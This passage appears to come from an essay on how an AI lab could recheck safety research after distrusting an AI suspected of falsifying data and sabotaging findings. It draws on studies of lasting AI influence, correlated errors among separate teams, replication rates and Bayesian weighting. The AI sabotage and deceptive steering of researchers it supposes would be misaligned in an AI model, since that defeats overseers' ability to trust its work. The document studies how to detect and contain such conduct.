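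This is some evidence that AI can narrow what a whole field studies, even while it helps individual careers, but it is weak evidence about a distrusted AI. The study counts many kinds of machine learning going back decades, most of them tools for analyzing data rather than assistants that propose research questions. Such tools work best where data are plentiful, which alone could draw people toward the same topics without any one system steering them. A single AI could also distort the few hundred papers on deception in language models without visibly changing an average across 41.3 million papers.

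A laboratory would learn more from its own records. It can list the papers and code its AI contributed to, then check who cited the papers and which public packages include the code. This would replace the invented 1% with a measured figure, though it would miss ideas that spread by word of mouth.

### What records can rescue

One reply to the skeptic is that exposure comes in degrees, and a laboratory that kept good records can often tell how much harm a leak did. Gesell complained that the Iran-Contra defendants treated the slightest exposure like an incurable disease. He thought it unimportant if a prosecutor overheard a fact that the prosecutor's own investigation had already confirmed.

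Even the judges who ruled for North allowed that a witness who had seen only a headline might be untainted. Wald cited a 1947 decision in which the Supreme Court accepted that a second confession is always, in a sense, the product of the first, but refused to hold that someone who once confessed under improper conditions could never make a usable confession later.

A log of leaks can show when anyone first noticed M reaching the team and which members heard about it, but it can't rule out other leaks. Walsh's staff reported about 75 exposures in nine months while trying hard to avoid them, so an empty log should worry the laboratory more than a full one, because a team that reports no exposures is probably not paying attention.

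The laboratory could test this by telling the team that it will plant some harmless remarks about an invented method, and then counting how many the members report. If they report 6 of 10 planted remarks and 3 real leaks, there were probably about 5 real leaks in all. The estimate would miss leaks that people could not have noticed, such as an assumption somebody absorbed from a paper years ago.

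Records from before the exposure can help with those older influences. If a researcher wrote in her notes before the AI's project that evasive answers count as deceptive, she didn't get that idea from the AI, even if she later read everything it wrote. Her view on that point is still usable, much as a witness's statement was still usable if Walsh's office had recorded it before the witness watched the hearings. Wald's objection applies here too, because researchers don't write down every thought in advance.

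Walsh had months of warning, but a laboratory will probably have none, so it would need to make these records routinely. Before assigning a question to an AI, the laboratory could ask two researchers to spend an hour writing down how they would study the question, what they would measure and what they expected to find. It would date and seal the pages. It would never open most of them, but if it later stopped trusting the AI, it would have at least a few judgments that the AI could not have influenced through that project.

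Sealed judgments serve the same purpose once a clean team has started. Suppose that on day 10 the team seals a plan that counts evasions as deception and lists three methods, but not training on admitted mistakes. On day 40 a visitor tells a member that this method works well, and on day 55 the team switches to it. The laboratory can keep the definition and the test as the team's own work and treat the switch as a result of the leak. If the sealed plan had already included the method, the team would have learned little from the visitor except that someone thought it worked.

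This is a less laborious version of the line-by-line inquiry that the appeals court wanted. A laboratory could make the full inquiry only for the few choices that would change its decision about the model, such as what counts as deception. For those, the team should have to show an independent source, as prosecutors must under Kastigar. For the rest, the laboratory could follow Wald and look closely only when it finds a specific sign of a leak.

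The records also address part of the skeptic's worry about false assurance, that a laboratory will call a team clean and then treat that as fact. The laboratory could instead report that two of the five members had read papers citing M, that one heard about M on day 40, and that the team had sealed its definition of deception by day 10. Readers can then decide how far to trust each part of the result, and give less weight to agreement with the AI on a point that had leaked.

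None of this helps much if the AI spread an assumption through a whole field before anyone kept records. If every available researcher learned to treat evasions as honest, their notes and sealed plans will all contain that assumption, and the log will be empty because nobody heard anything new. A laboratory in that position might do better to recruit someone from outside the field, perhaps a fraud investigator or a psychologist who studies lying, and accept that they will need time to learn how language models work.

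## Does an AI's influence on people last after it is discredited?

A laboratory could avoid most of the trouble of shielding a clean team if its exposed researchers, on learning that the AI was untrustworthy, could set aside what it had told them about method M and reconsider the question. People who favor checking the work and people who favor a clean team first disagree about a factual question, whether an AI's influence ends when people stop trusting it. The first group has to believe that reconsidering mostly succeeds, and the second that it mostly fails because researchers can't reliably tell the AI's ideas from their own.

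No known experiment tests this on researchers. The closest studies measured people's judgment after exposing them to a flawed AI or an unreliable human source. Some studies never told participants that the source was unreliable, and others warned them before they started. In a few, participants found out afterwards, as researchers would if their laboratory caught its AI falsifying results, but these studies used human sources rather than an AI.

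### When nobody says the AI is wrong

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes three experiments using a simulated medical task. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples, each with 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. For half the participants, more dark cells than light meant disease, and for the other half, more light cells than dark did. Some participants also saw an AI's recommendation above each picture. These recommendations, which the researchers had fixed in advance, were right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. None of those ten appeared early on, so the AI looked reliable at first.

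The first experiment tested only whether people follow such advice. On average, psychology students who had the AI got 2.2 of the ten samples wrong, and those working alone got 0.7 wrong.

In the second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, the researchers switched the AI off after 60 samples and had everyone classify 25 more. On the kind of sample the AI always got wrong, people who had its advice made errors 35% of the time while it was on and 18% of the time after it was switched off. People who never had the AI made errors 6% of the time in the first 60 samples and 5% in the last 25. A little under half of the extra errors therefore persisted after the AI was switched off.

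The 25 new samples included five with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never labeled. On average, former users put 2.9 of the five in the category that matched the AI's mistake, compared with 2.2 for people who had not used the AI. The difference is small, but it means the bias had spread to cases the AI had not advised on.

In the third experiment, 197 people did 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, in either order. Those who started with the AI had an error rate of 37% with it and 33% after it was gone, a drop too small to be statistically significant. Those who started alone had an error rate of 7%, which rose to 37% with the AI, so doing the task well alone first did not protect them.

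In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI make mistakes. But a person can notice that an AI is sometimes wrong without noticing that it is always wrong about the same thing, which they would need to know to see what to correct.

Vicente and Matute consider whether people stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to start again, or learned a wrong rule from the AI. The results for the evenly split samples favor the second explanation, as does the very small drop in errors in the third experiment. The second would be worse for a laboratory, because attention comes back with practice, while a researcher who has learned a wrong rule will go on applying it even when paying close attention.

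People also varied widely around these averages. In the third experiment, the mean error rate after the AI was gone was 33%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Because error rates can only range from 0 to 100%, a spread that wide means some people copied most of the AI's mistakes and many copied almost none.

Influence can also build up gradually. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but a first group of 50 people called 53% of the sets sad. The researchers trained a neural network on those answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad, because favoring the more common answer helps predict noisy data.

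New participants then did the task, seeing the network's answer only after giving their own so that they couldn't copy it. Working alone, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. With the network they averaged 56.3%, and by the last of six blocks of trials they had reached 61.4%. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no drift. When the researchers passed the network off as another person, the drift was smaller but still there.

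In another of their experiments, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the share made them overestimate it too, and an accurate algorithm made them more accurate. The two had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Researchers will probably underestimate how much a bad AI influenced them. But months of working with an AI that was right about most things may also have improved their judgment, and a laboratory that replaces them loses that improvement.

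Most of these measurements were taken while the AI was still advising people. The exception tested people after they had seen pictures from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. When asked for a financial manager, Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time. Before and after seeing its pictures, participants chose which of six people in photographs was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. But the second test came immediately after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say researchers still need to find out how long such effects last.

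### Are experts safer?

A laboratory's researchers know far more about their subject than these participants knew about invented diseases. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides some evidence on whether knowledge helps. In the study, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present in each set. Some worked alone, some got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

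The researchers separated two things that an ordinary accuracy score mixes together. Let H be the share of real themes a person accepts and F the share of absent themes the person wrongly accepts. Z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

measures how well the person tells real themes from absent ones, and

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

measures how much evidence the person wants before saying yes. Suppose one person accepts 70% of real themes and 20% of absent ones, and another accepts 80% and 30%. If half the themes are real, both are right 75% of the time, and both have a d′ of 1.37. But c is 0.16 for the first person and −0.16 for the second, who says yes on weaker evidence.

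Overall accuracy did not differ between the groups, but the decision threshold, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the groups that got the AI's recommendations than among people working alone. It did not fall significantly among people who only got tools for exploring the evidence. A safety researcher with a lowered threshold would approve more methods that work and more that don't, and a count of correct decisions might not show the change.

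People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to c. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this result, because their "experts" were members of the public who happened to know more about the task, and everyone did only 20 puzzles. The result also shows only that knowledge doesn't predict the threshold, which is not quite the same as showing that the AI moved everyone's threshold equally far. The experiment does undermine the assumption that someone who is good at a task must have kept their own standard of evidence.

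The one report about real professionals is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). After clinicians repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions about a kidney condition in children, their own decisions changed unintentionally, apparently because they had intuitively worked out what the model was relying on. Nobody had discredited the model, so the case shows that experts can absorb an AI's criteria but not whether they can drop them once the AI is discredited.

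### When people get a warning first

Researchers at an AI company already know that AI systems make mistakes, and many of them study exactly that. In this respect they resemble people who got a warning before they started, which is what Vicente and Matute went on to test with the same tissue samples. In the first of three experiments, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make errors. These are the error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong:

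| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| First | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second | No warning | 24–35% | 24–31% |
| Second | General warning | 15–19% | 13–14% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

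(The second experiment has ranges because the AI missed the disease for some participants and saw it where it wasn't for others.)

Warned participants made between about a third and two thirds fewer errors than unwarned participants once they no longer had the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant in the first and third experiments. In the second, the warning had a clear effect over the task as a whole.

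The third experiment is the most useful because it included people who had never received the AI's advice. The warned participants, at 15%, did not differ significantly from these people, which Vicente and Matute take as a sign that the warning protected them. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the warning removed most of the AI's influence or only some of it. The warning also had almost no effect while the AI was still giving advice.

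People copied the AI's mistakes even when they had a fairly accurate idea of how often it failed. In the first experiment, the participants who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, when the true rate was 17%, and they copied its mistakes most. The warnings in the first two experiments also made no significant difference to how people classified the evenly split samples.

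General wariness of AI therefore helps a laboratory somewhat, but relying on it would be unwise, because the researchers had been wary all along and had still decided that this AI was good enough to work with.

### When people find out afterwards

A warning beforehand can change how people take in advice, but people who learn that advice was unreliable only after building on it have to undo its influence. Psychologists have studied this mostly with news stories, and they call the lasting influence of discredited information the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that a warehouse burned down and that flammable materials had been carelessly stored there. Later they read that the claim about the materials was untrue. When asked why the fire spread so fast, many still mention the flammable materials.

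The main explanation is that people don't completely update their mental model, the picture of events they build as they read. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The careless storage explains the fire, so removing it leaves an uncomfortable gap, and some people prefer a complete story that is wrong to an incomplete one that is correct. Learning that arsonists started the fire fills the gap, and the false explanation then influences people much less. A rival explanation is that people remember both the claim and its retraction, but the claim comes to mind more easily.

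Researchers who relied on M have a gap of this kind. M explained why the new model seemed honest, and perhaps why two later projects turned out as they did. Telling these researchers "We no longer know whether M works" removes that explanation without replacing it. By this reasoning, exposed researchers would find it easier to give up M if someone showed them what it actually does, such as teaching a model to dodge questions.

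#### Discrediting the source

News of fraud in another project would discredit the AI without correcting its claim about M. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, measured how much that achieves. Their 292 participants read short news articles, some containing a false claim, such as a researcher's statement that a blood pressure drug treats menopause symptoms. The article might then reveal that the drug's maker had funded her, or have a doctor say that the claim was false, or do both. Each of these challenges also told readers to disregard the claim. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants answered questions that showed how far they relied on it:

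| What the article contained | Reliance on the claim (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 |
| The claim, unchallenged | 6.87 |
| The claim and an attack on its source | 5.17 |
| The claim and a correction | 4.62 |
| The claim, an attack on its source and a correction | 4.17 |

The claim had raised reliance by 2.76 points. Discrediting the source removed 62% of that increase, correcting the claim removed 82%, and doing both removed nearly all of it.

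Some of the influence that remained after the attack on the source may have been reasonable, because a scientist with a conflict of interest can still be right.

In a second experiment, with 564 people, the researchers also told readers that the source had a history of false claims, which is closer to what a laboratory would know about its AI. This removed about 70% of the claim's effect when the source was a person and 58% when it was a magazine or other outlet. Ecker and colleagues suggest that people forgive outlets more easily because outlets publish so much. People might forgive an AI that has produced hundreds of results for the same reason.

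These figures support the people who would rather check the work, at least for M itself. If exposed researchers learn that the AI is dishonest and then see M fail a good test, they have seen both the source discredited and the claim corrected, so little influence should remain. But they would get no such correction for the AI's smaller suggestions that nobody thought to test, such as counting a vague answer as an honest one. They would know only that the AI was generally untrustworthy.

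#### Learning about the source too late

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports a more discouraging result. The 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in the river. A man named in the report said a drug company had dumped chemicals there, and another man later said there was no evidence against the company. Each man was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had spread false information.

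Half the participants learned this about each man just before reading his statement. The others learned it only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about what was going on, which made them think the story through. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on other things, including arithmetic and *The Great Gatsby*, before saying how much they agreed with claims such as that the company should take responsibility.

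People who knew in advance that the accuser was an unreliable blogger blamed the company less. Among people who found out afterwards, whether he was a blogger or a journalist made no detectable difference. Before they learned he was a blogger, they had believed him about as much as others believed the reliable journalist. The answers to the nine questions fit incomplete updating. What people thought had happened, just after reading the retraction, predicted how much they still blamed the company later.

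Ecker and colleagues found that discrediting a source afterwards greatly reduces its influence, while Hey and colleagues found no effect. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Ecker's readers learned about the source immediately, were told to disregard the claim, and took the test about a minute later. Hey's readers had already reasoned from the claim when they learned about the source, were not told to disregard it, and had 45 minutes to forget what kind of source it was. Hey and colleagues think forgetting is an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule it out. Everyone in their experiment also read a retraction, which by itself lowered belief in the accusation and so left less belief for news about the accuser to change.

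Like Hey's participants, exposed researchers would have thought hard about the AI's claims before they learned the truth about it. They would also get a blunt and specific message, as Ecker's participants did, and are unlikely to forget it. A reasonable guess is that the announcement would help a good deal but leave some of the AI's influence in place, mostly on matters where people had built the most reasoning on what it told them.

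Discredited information does not always keep influencing people. Mickelberg and colleagues had people form an impression of a man called John from 27 statements, most of them dull. One was damaging, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants saw it retracted a few statements later. The retracted statement still harmed John's reputation in only one of three experiments. In the other two, people discounted it completely.

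One theory is that people find a false claim harder to discard when it explains other things they know than when it stands alone. The AI's definition of deception would then be harder to discard than a single number like 4%, since every later result rests on the definition. But Mickelberg and colleagues gave the damaging claim some support, such as a visit by John and his wife to a marriage therapist, and the results were still mixed. The theory may be right, but their experiments do little to confirm it.

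### From short tasks to months of research

The participants in the warning experiments worked for about 13 minutes and were paid about £1.30. A research team might have spent half a year on Method M. This difference could make the AI's influence on researchers stronger or weaker than it was in these studies.

Long exposure probably strengthens an AI's influence. In both the face experiment and the tissue experiments, people followed the AI more the longer they worked with it. Researchers also run experiments, write papers and defend conclusions based on an AI's ideas, and each of these gives them a new reason to believe those ideas. Some have built a reputation on M, while the volunteers in the tissue experiments had no reputation at stake.

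On the other hand, the volunteers who had used the faulty AI couldn't look anything up or talk to anyone. They had little reason to go back over their answers, and nobody told them which samples they had misclassified. Researchers can reread their logs, ask a colleague to attack their reasoning, and run an experiment that shows they were wrong. A researcher who specializes in deception also had views on the subject before using the AI, while a volunteer who has seen 60 pictures has no other ideas about the disease to fall back on.

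The tissue task still gives reason to doubt that expertise will solve the problem. The evidence was on the screen the whole time, and people without the AI got about 95% of the critical samples right, so its former users could have done the same by looking. In safety research the right answer is much harder to see, and someone who has picked up a poor rule will get fewer signs of that.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how long the influence lasts. The longest delay between the end of the influence and the test was 45 minutes. A laboratory that stopped trusting its AI in March might ask its staff to reconsider M in May. By then the influence might have faded, or the researchers might have forgotten which assumptions they had meant to re-examine.

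### An experiment on working researchers

An experiment could get much closer to the laboratory's situation. The one below combines features of the studies above, and its numbers are illustrative.

Eighty AI researchers each spend 40 hours over a month designing and running a test for deception with help from an AI assistant. The work involves eight decisions. For each one, a panel of specialists has agreed beforehand that one option is clearly worse, such as counting evasive answers as honest or testing only single replies instead of whole conversations. For each researcher, the organizers pick four decisions at random and have the assistant steer toward the worse option. The assistant stays neutral on the other four. Researchers run their tests and write up the results so that they build on what the assistant told them.

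The organizers have the assistant invent data in another project. At the end of the month, half of the participants learn about this and the other half hear nothing. Two weeks later, everyone designs a new test for deception from scratch, with no AI and no access to their old files. Judges record the eight decisions without knowing how the assistant steered any participant.

The assistant's remaining influence is how much more often researchers who know about the fraud choose the worse option on steered decisions than on neutral ones. Suppose that researchers who weren't told about the fraud choose the worse option on 45% of steered decisions and 20% of neutral ones, while those who were told choose it on 30% and 20%. The assistant's influence was 25 percentage points, and learning about the fraud removed 15 of them, leaving 10. If it removed all 25, the researchers who had been exposed to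 the assistant's work could simply reconsider their decisions.

The study can be small because it compares each researcher's steered decisions with their own neutral ones. Forty researchers making eight decisions each would produce 160 steered and 160 neutral decisions. That is enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from a rate of 35% fairly reliably, if the decisions are roughly independent. It would take more researchers to measure precisely how much it helped to tell them the AI had been discredited.

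Two additions would make the results more useful. Before the new test, the organizers could ask researchers which of their habits came from the assistant and check whether those are the ones it steered. After the test, they could show everyone the list of steered decisions and let them revise. If that removes the remaining influence, a laboratory could keep its exposed experts and focus on finding out exactly what the AI had pushed for.

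Consent is awkward because telling volunteers that the assistant may be dishonest warns them, and the experiment then measures something else. Volunteers would have to agree in advance that the organizers may withhold some details. The organizers would have to give them a full explanation at the end and keep the month's results out of real safety work.

The study should also include unexposed people from a neighboring field, since they are the most likely recruits for a clean team. The AI hasn't influenced them, but they know less about testing language models. If inexperience leads them to choose the worse option 35% of the time, the exposed experts in the example would still do better, choosing it 30% of the time on decisions where the AI had misled them and 20% of the time on the rest.

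## What it means when the two teams agree or disagree

Even a clean team that the distrusted AI never influenced can make the same mistake as the AI, and the laboratory would then take their matching wrong answers as confirmation. So people who agree that an AI's influence lasts may still disagree about clean teams, because some expect separate teams to make different mistakes and others don't.

Two teams' errors are independent if a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. If each team is wrong on one question in ten and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one question in a hundred. Some engineers hoped to use this principle to build extremely reliable software. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer.

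### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each program passed 200 test inputs, Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million more.

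Individually, the programs were good. They failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average, though the worst failed on about 9,000 and six never failed. But different programs failed on the same inputs so often that Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, at the 99% confidence level.

If three programs each fail independently on 0.07% of inputs, at least two of them will fail together on about 1.5 inputs in a million (3 × 0.0007²). The actual rate for groups of three was about 40 in a million, according to Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Majority voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17, rather than the factor of nearly 500 expected if the programs had failed independently.

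The critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students. They said the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". They thought the experiment's programmers had tested too little and worked without documented rules of isolation, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

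Knight and Leveson replied that they had isolated their programmers in the same way as their critics had, and that some of their programmers also lived 3,000 miles apart and didn't know each other. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. One program, written by someone with more than ten years of professional experience, had failures that correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

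They also argued that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing, because a vote goes wrong when two programs fail on the same input. In their experiment, faults that looked unrelated often caused this. The critics had not tested their six programs for independence, and their 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that the programs hardly differed. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had collected the same kind of data on 20 programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

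The reply is convincing on independence. It leaves open whether a better process would reduce the overlap in failures, which Knight and Leveson said nobody had tested in a controlled experiment. For a laboratory planning a clean room, the most important detail is that none of these programmers had seen another's work. They met the clean-room standard for isolation, and their programs still failed on some of the same inputs.

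### Why people who never meet make the same mistake

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found a good example when they repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. At least two of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made mistakes on two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that holds them, so the program wrongly reports that they don't fit.

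A person could plausibly do the same. The circle through three points is standard geometry, and the shortcut works for many triangles, so a program that uses it can pass 200 tests. Using agents from different companies and writing the programs in different languages did not remove the problem. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

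Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already modeled why this happens. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a particular input. θ is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. Two separate programs both fail on that input with probability θ², so averaged over all inputs

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var is the variance, a measure of how much θ varies. The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. For example, suppose nobody fails on 90% of inputs and half of all programs fail on the other 10%. Each program then fails 5% of the time. Independence would have two programs failing together 0.25% of the time, but they actually do so 2.5% of the time, ten times as often, even if the programmers never speak to each other.

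Evasive answers may be a hard case of this kind in deception research. People defining deception from scratch will probably think of false statements first, so a clean team could leave out evasions just as the AI did. The clean team in the worked example thought of evasions only because the example would not have worked otherwise.

The wording of the task can also cause shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a specification that was ambiguous about how to compare angles. A clean team's brief could mislead it in the same way, particularly if the distrusted AI started from similar wording.

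Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programmers who use different methods. For methods A and B, the extra term becomes the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which measures how far inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, and then two programs fail together less often than independence predicts. The abstract of *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* says that diverse methods make simultaneous failures less likely.

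This suggests that a clean team should use a different method from the AI's, as well as work separately from it. If the AI had a program score each statement as true or false, the clean team might ask users what they believed after talking to the model. Asking users is more likely to reveal evasions, which the program could easily miss. It is difficult to say how much the laboratory would gain. Even for software, where researchers can count failures, *Modeling software design diversity* reports clear evidence that a second version helps but no agreement about how much.

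### How often honest researchers disagree

Before a laboratory interprets a disagreement, it needs to know how often competent researchers disagree when nobody has misled them. The best recent figures come from SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA to test claims in social and behavioral science papers published from 2009 to 2018. *Nature* published SCORE's three main studies in April 2026.

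In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) recruited 457 analysts to re-examine one claim from each of 100 papers. At least five analysts worked separately on each claim, using the original data and whatever analysis they thought best. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The analysts assigned to a claim all backed the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

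The size of the effect matched less often. The researchers measured it with Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages, expressed in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original figure, and 57% came within 0.20. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert differed from the original just as often, so lack of skill doesn't seem to be the reason.

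In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Miske, Abatayo and colleagues asked analysts only to repeat each paper's original analysis on the same data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when their authors had shared both data and code. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, 38% reproduced at least approximately and 11% precisely.

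The figures for rebuilt datasets come from only about 40 papers. Miske and colleagues also warn that a failed reproduction doesn't prove the original was wrong, because the analyst may have made an error or the paper may have left out a step.

The third study collected new data, which is closest to what a clean team would do. The Center for Open Science reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern. On average, the new effects were less than half the size of the original ones. The reanalyses of old data also tended to find smaller effects than the papers reported. So if a clean team finds that M works less well than the AI said, the same usually happens when honest human research is redone.

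A team is also less likely to agree with the original work if it knows less about it. *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 85 teams tried to reproduce the numbers in a study of immigration and support for social policy. The researchers randomly chose 39 teams to receive the paper and its code, and gave the other 46 only a description of the methods and the direction of the results. The first group matched the direction and statistical significance of 96% of the results, and the second group matched 89%. The gap was much wider for matches within 1% of the original number, which the first group achieved 77% of the time and the second group 48%. A laboratory that tells its clean team less should therefore expect more disagreements that have nothing to do with the AI.

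SCORE's agreement rates may not carry over to AI safety. Its analysts agreed with the original conclusion 13 percentage points more often for experiments than for observational studies, and a test of M is an experiment that the laboratory can control and repeat, so agreement could be higher. But SCORE's analysts had the original paper, which may have drawn them toward its methods. A clean team would start from the question without seeing the paper, which could make agreement lower.

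### What each outcome does to belief in M

Suppose the laboratory's own staff have run some tests and think there is a 70% chance that M works, meaning that it closes at least a third of the gap to perfect honesty. A clean team then tests M. If M works, the team confirms it 75% of the time. If M doesn't work, the team wrongly confirms it 5% of the time. These numbers are all invented, though the 75% is close to the rate at which SCORE's analysts reached the original conclusion. By Bayes' rule, the probability that M works if the team agrees is

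(0.70 × 0.75) / (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.05) = 0.525 / 0.540 ≈ 0.97

and if the team disagrees it is

(0.70 × 0.25) / (0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.175 / 0.460 ≈ 0.38

Now suppose that the AI's definition of deception leaked to the team, so that it would wrongly confirm M 40% of the time:

| Chance that the team confirms M if M doesn't work | Belief in M if the team agrees | Belief in M if it disagrees |
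|---|---|---|
| 5% (no leak) | 97% | 38% |
| 40% (leak) | 81% | 49% |

Agreement between the two teams lowers the chance that M is useless from 30% to about 3% if nothing leaked, but only to 19% if something did, which is a small improvement for months of work.

Like a leak, shared test questions or a common human mistake can raise the rate of false confirmation. Suppose people who had never heard of M would still be fooled 30% of the time because they too overlook evasions. Agreement from a perfectly isolated team would then raise belief to 85%, compared with 81% from the team with the leak, so isolating the team would add little. The value of a clean team therefore depends on how many of the exposed researchers' errors come from the AI rather than being ones they would have made anyway.

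The table is also based on the assumption that a leak doesn't change how often the team confirms a method that works. But a team that has heard good things about M might try harder to get it working. If it would confirm a working M 95% of the time and a useless one 40% of the time, its agreement raises belief that M works to 85%, and its disagreement lowers it to 16%. In that case, rejection by a team that expected M to work is strong evidence against M, so a leak is a poor reason to discard a negative result.

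A loose rule for what counts as agreement makes agreement more common but less informative. If any drop in deceptive answers counts, for example, a useless method will pass about half the time by luck.

#### Disagreement and sabotage

A disagreement is weak evidence that the AI sabotaged its work. Suppose the AI sabotaged 5% of its findings, and a clean team would disagree with 95% of the sabotaged findings and 26% of the honest ones, the rate at which SCORE's analysts disagreed. A disagreement then raises the chance that a finding was sabotaged from 5% to only about 16%.

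Disagreements across many findings would be more informative than a single one. At SCORE's rate, a clean team that rechecked 20 honest findings would disagree with about five, so 15 disagreements would need some other explanation. That could be sabotage, careless work by the AI, or an inexperienced clean team. Opposite results would be more suspicious than weaker ones, because SCORE's analysts reached the opposite conclusion only 2% of the time.

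#### A second clean team

In the version without a leak, one clean team's agreement leaves a 2.8% chance that M doesn't work. A second clean team's agreement would lower that chance to 0.2%, but only if its errors were independent of the first team's.

But false claims vary in difficulty, just as the inputs to a program do. Suppose nine in ten false claims fool nobody and the tenth fools half of all teams. Each team still wrongly confirms 5% of false claims, but two teams both wrongly confirm 2.5% of them instead of 0.25%. The second team's agreement then only reduces the chance that M doesn't work from 2.8% to 1.9%. A second team that used different methods would probably help more, because the same claims might not fool it.

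### Finding the source of a difference

When the clean team and the AI disagree about M, the judges must find out why before deciding which answer the safety argument needs. Breznau and colleagues did something similar when they read through all 85 teams' work. They found 29 plain mistakes, such as copying a line of code and forgetting to change the variable name, and 62 places where a team had followed its own routine in a reasonable way that differed from the original study. Some had classed people who help in a family business as unemployed, while the original counted them as part-time workers.

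It makes sense for judges to look for plain mistakes first, because both sides will usually accept a correction. When Breznau and colleagues fixed the 14 mistakes that had an obvious fix, agreement on direction and significance rose from 92.5% to 95.2%. Differences in routine choices take more work to resolve, since someone has to decide which choice was better or whether the question allows both.

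The judges can find out which choices matter by changing them one at a time. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same stock market data and six hypotheses to test. When the agents estimated how fast trading volume had changed, the middle half of their answers covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year. A single choice, whether to count volume in dollars or in shares, explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. But for one of the other hypotheses, the most important choice explained only 14% of the variation.

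Suppose the AI and the clean team differed on five things when they tested M: the starting model, the training examples, the definition of deception, the test conversations and the scoring program. The judges could begin with the AI's version and replace one item at a time with the clean team's. That takes six tests, including the original. If no single change accounts for the difference, some of the choices must interact, and the judges may need to try all 32 combinations (2⁵). Only the first two items affect training, so four trained models would be enough for all 32.

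The judges will need the code and working records for this. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Stanford researchers gave AI agents different personas, and the agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Yet 78% of the agents' reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Two competent-looking reports on M could likewise contradict each other without showing where their analyses diverged.

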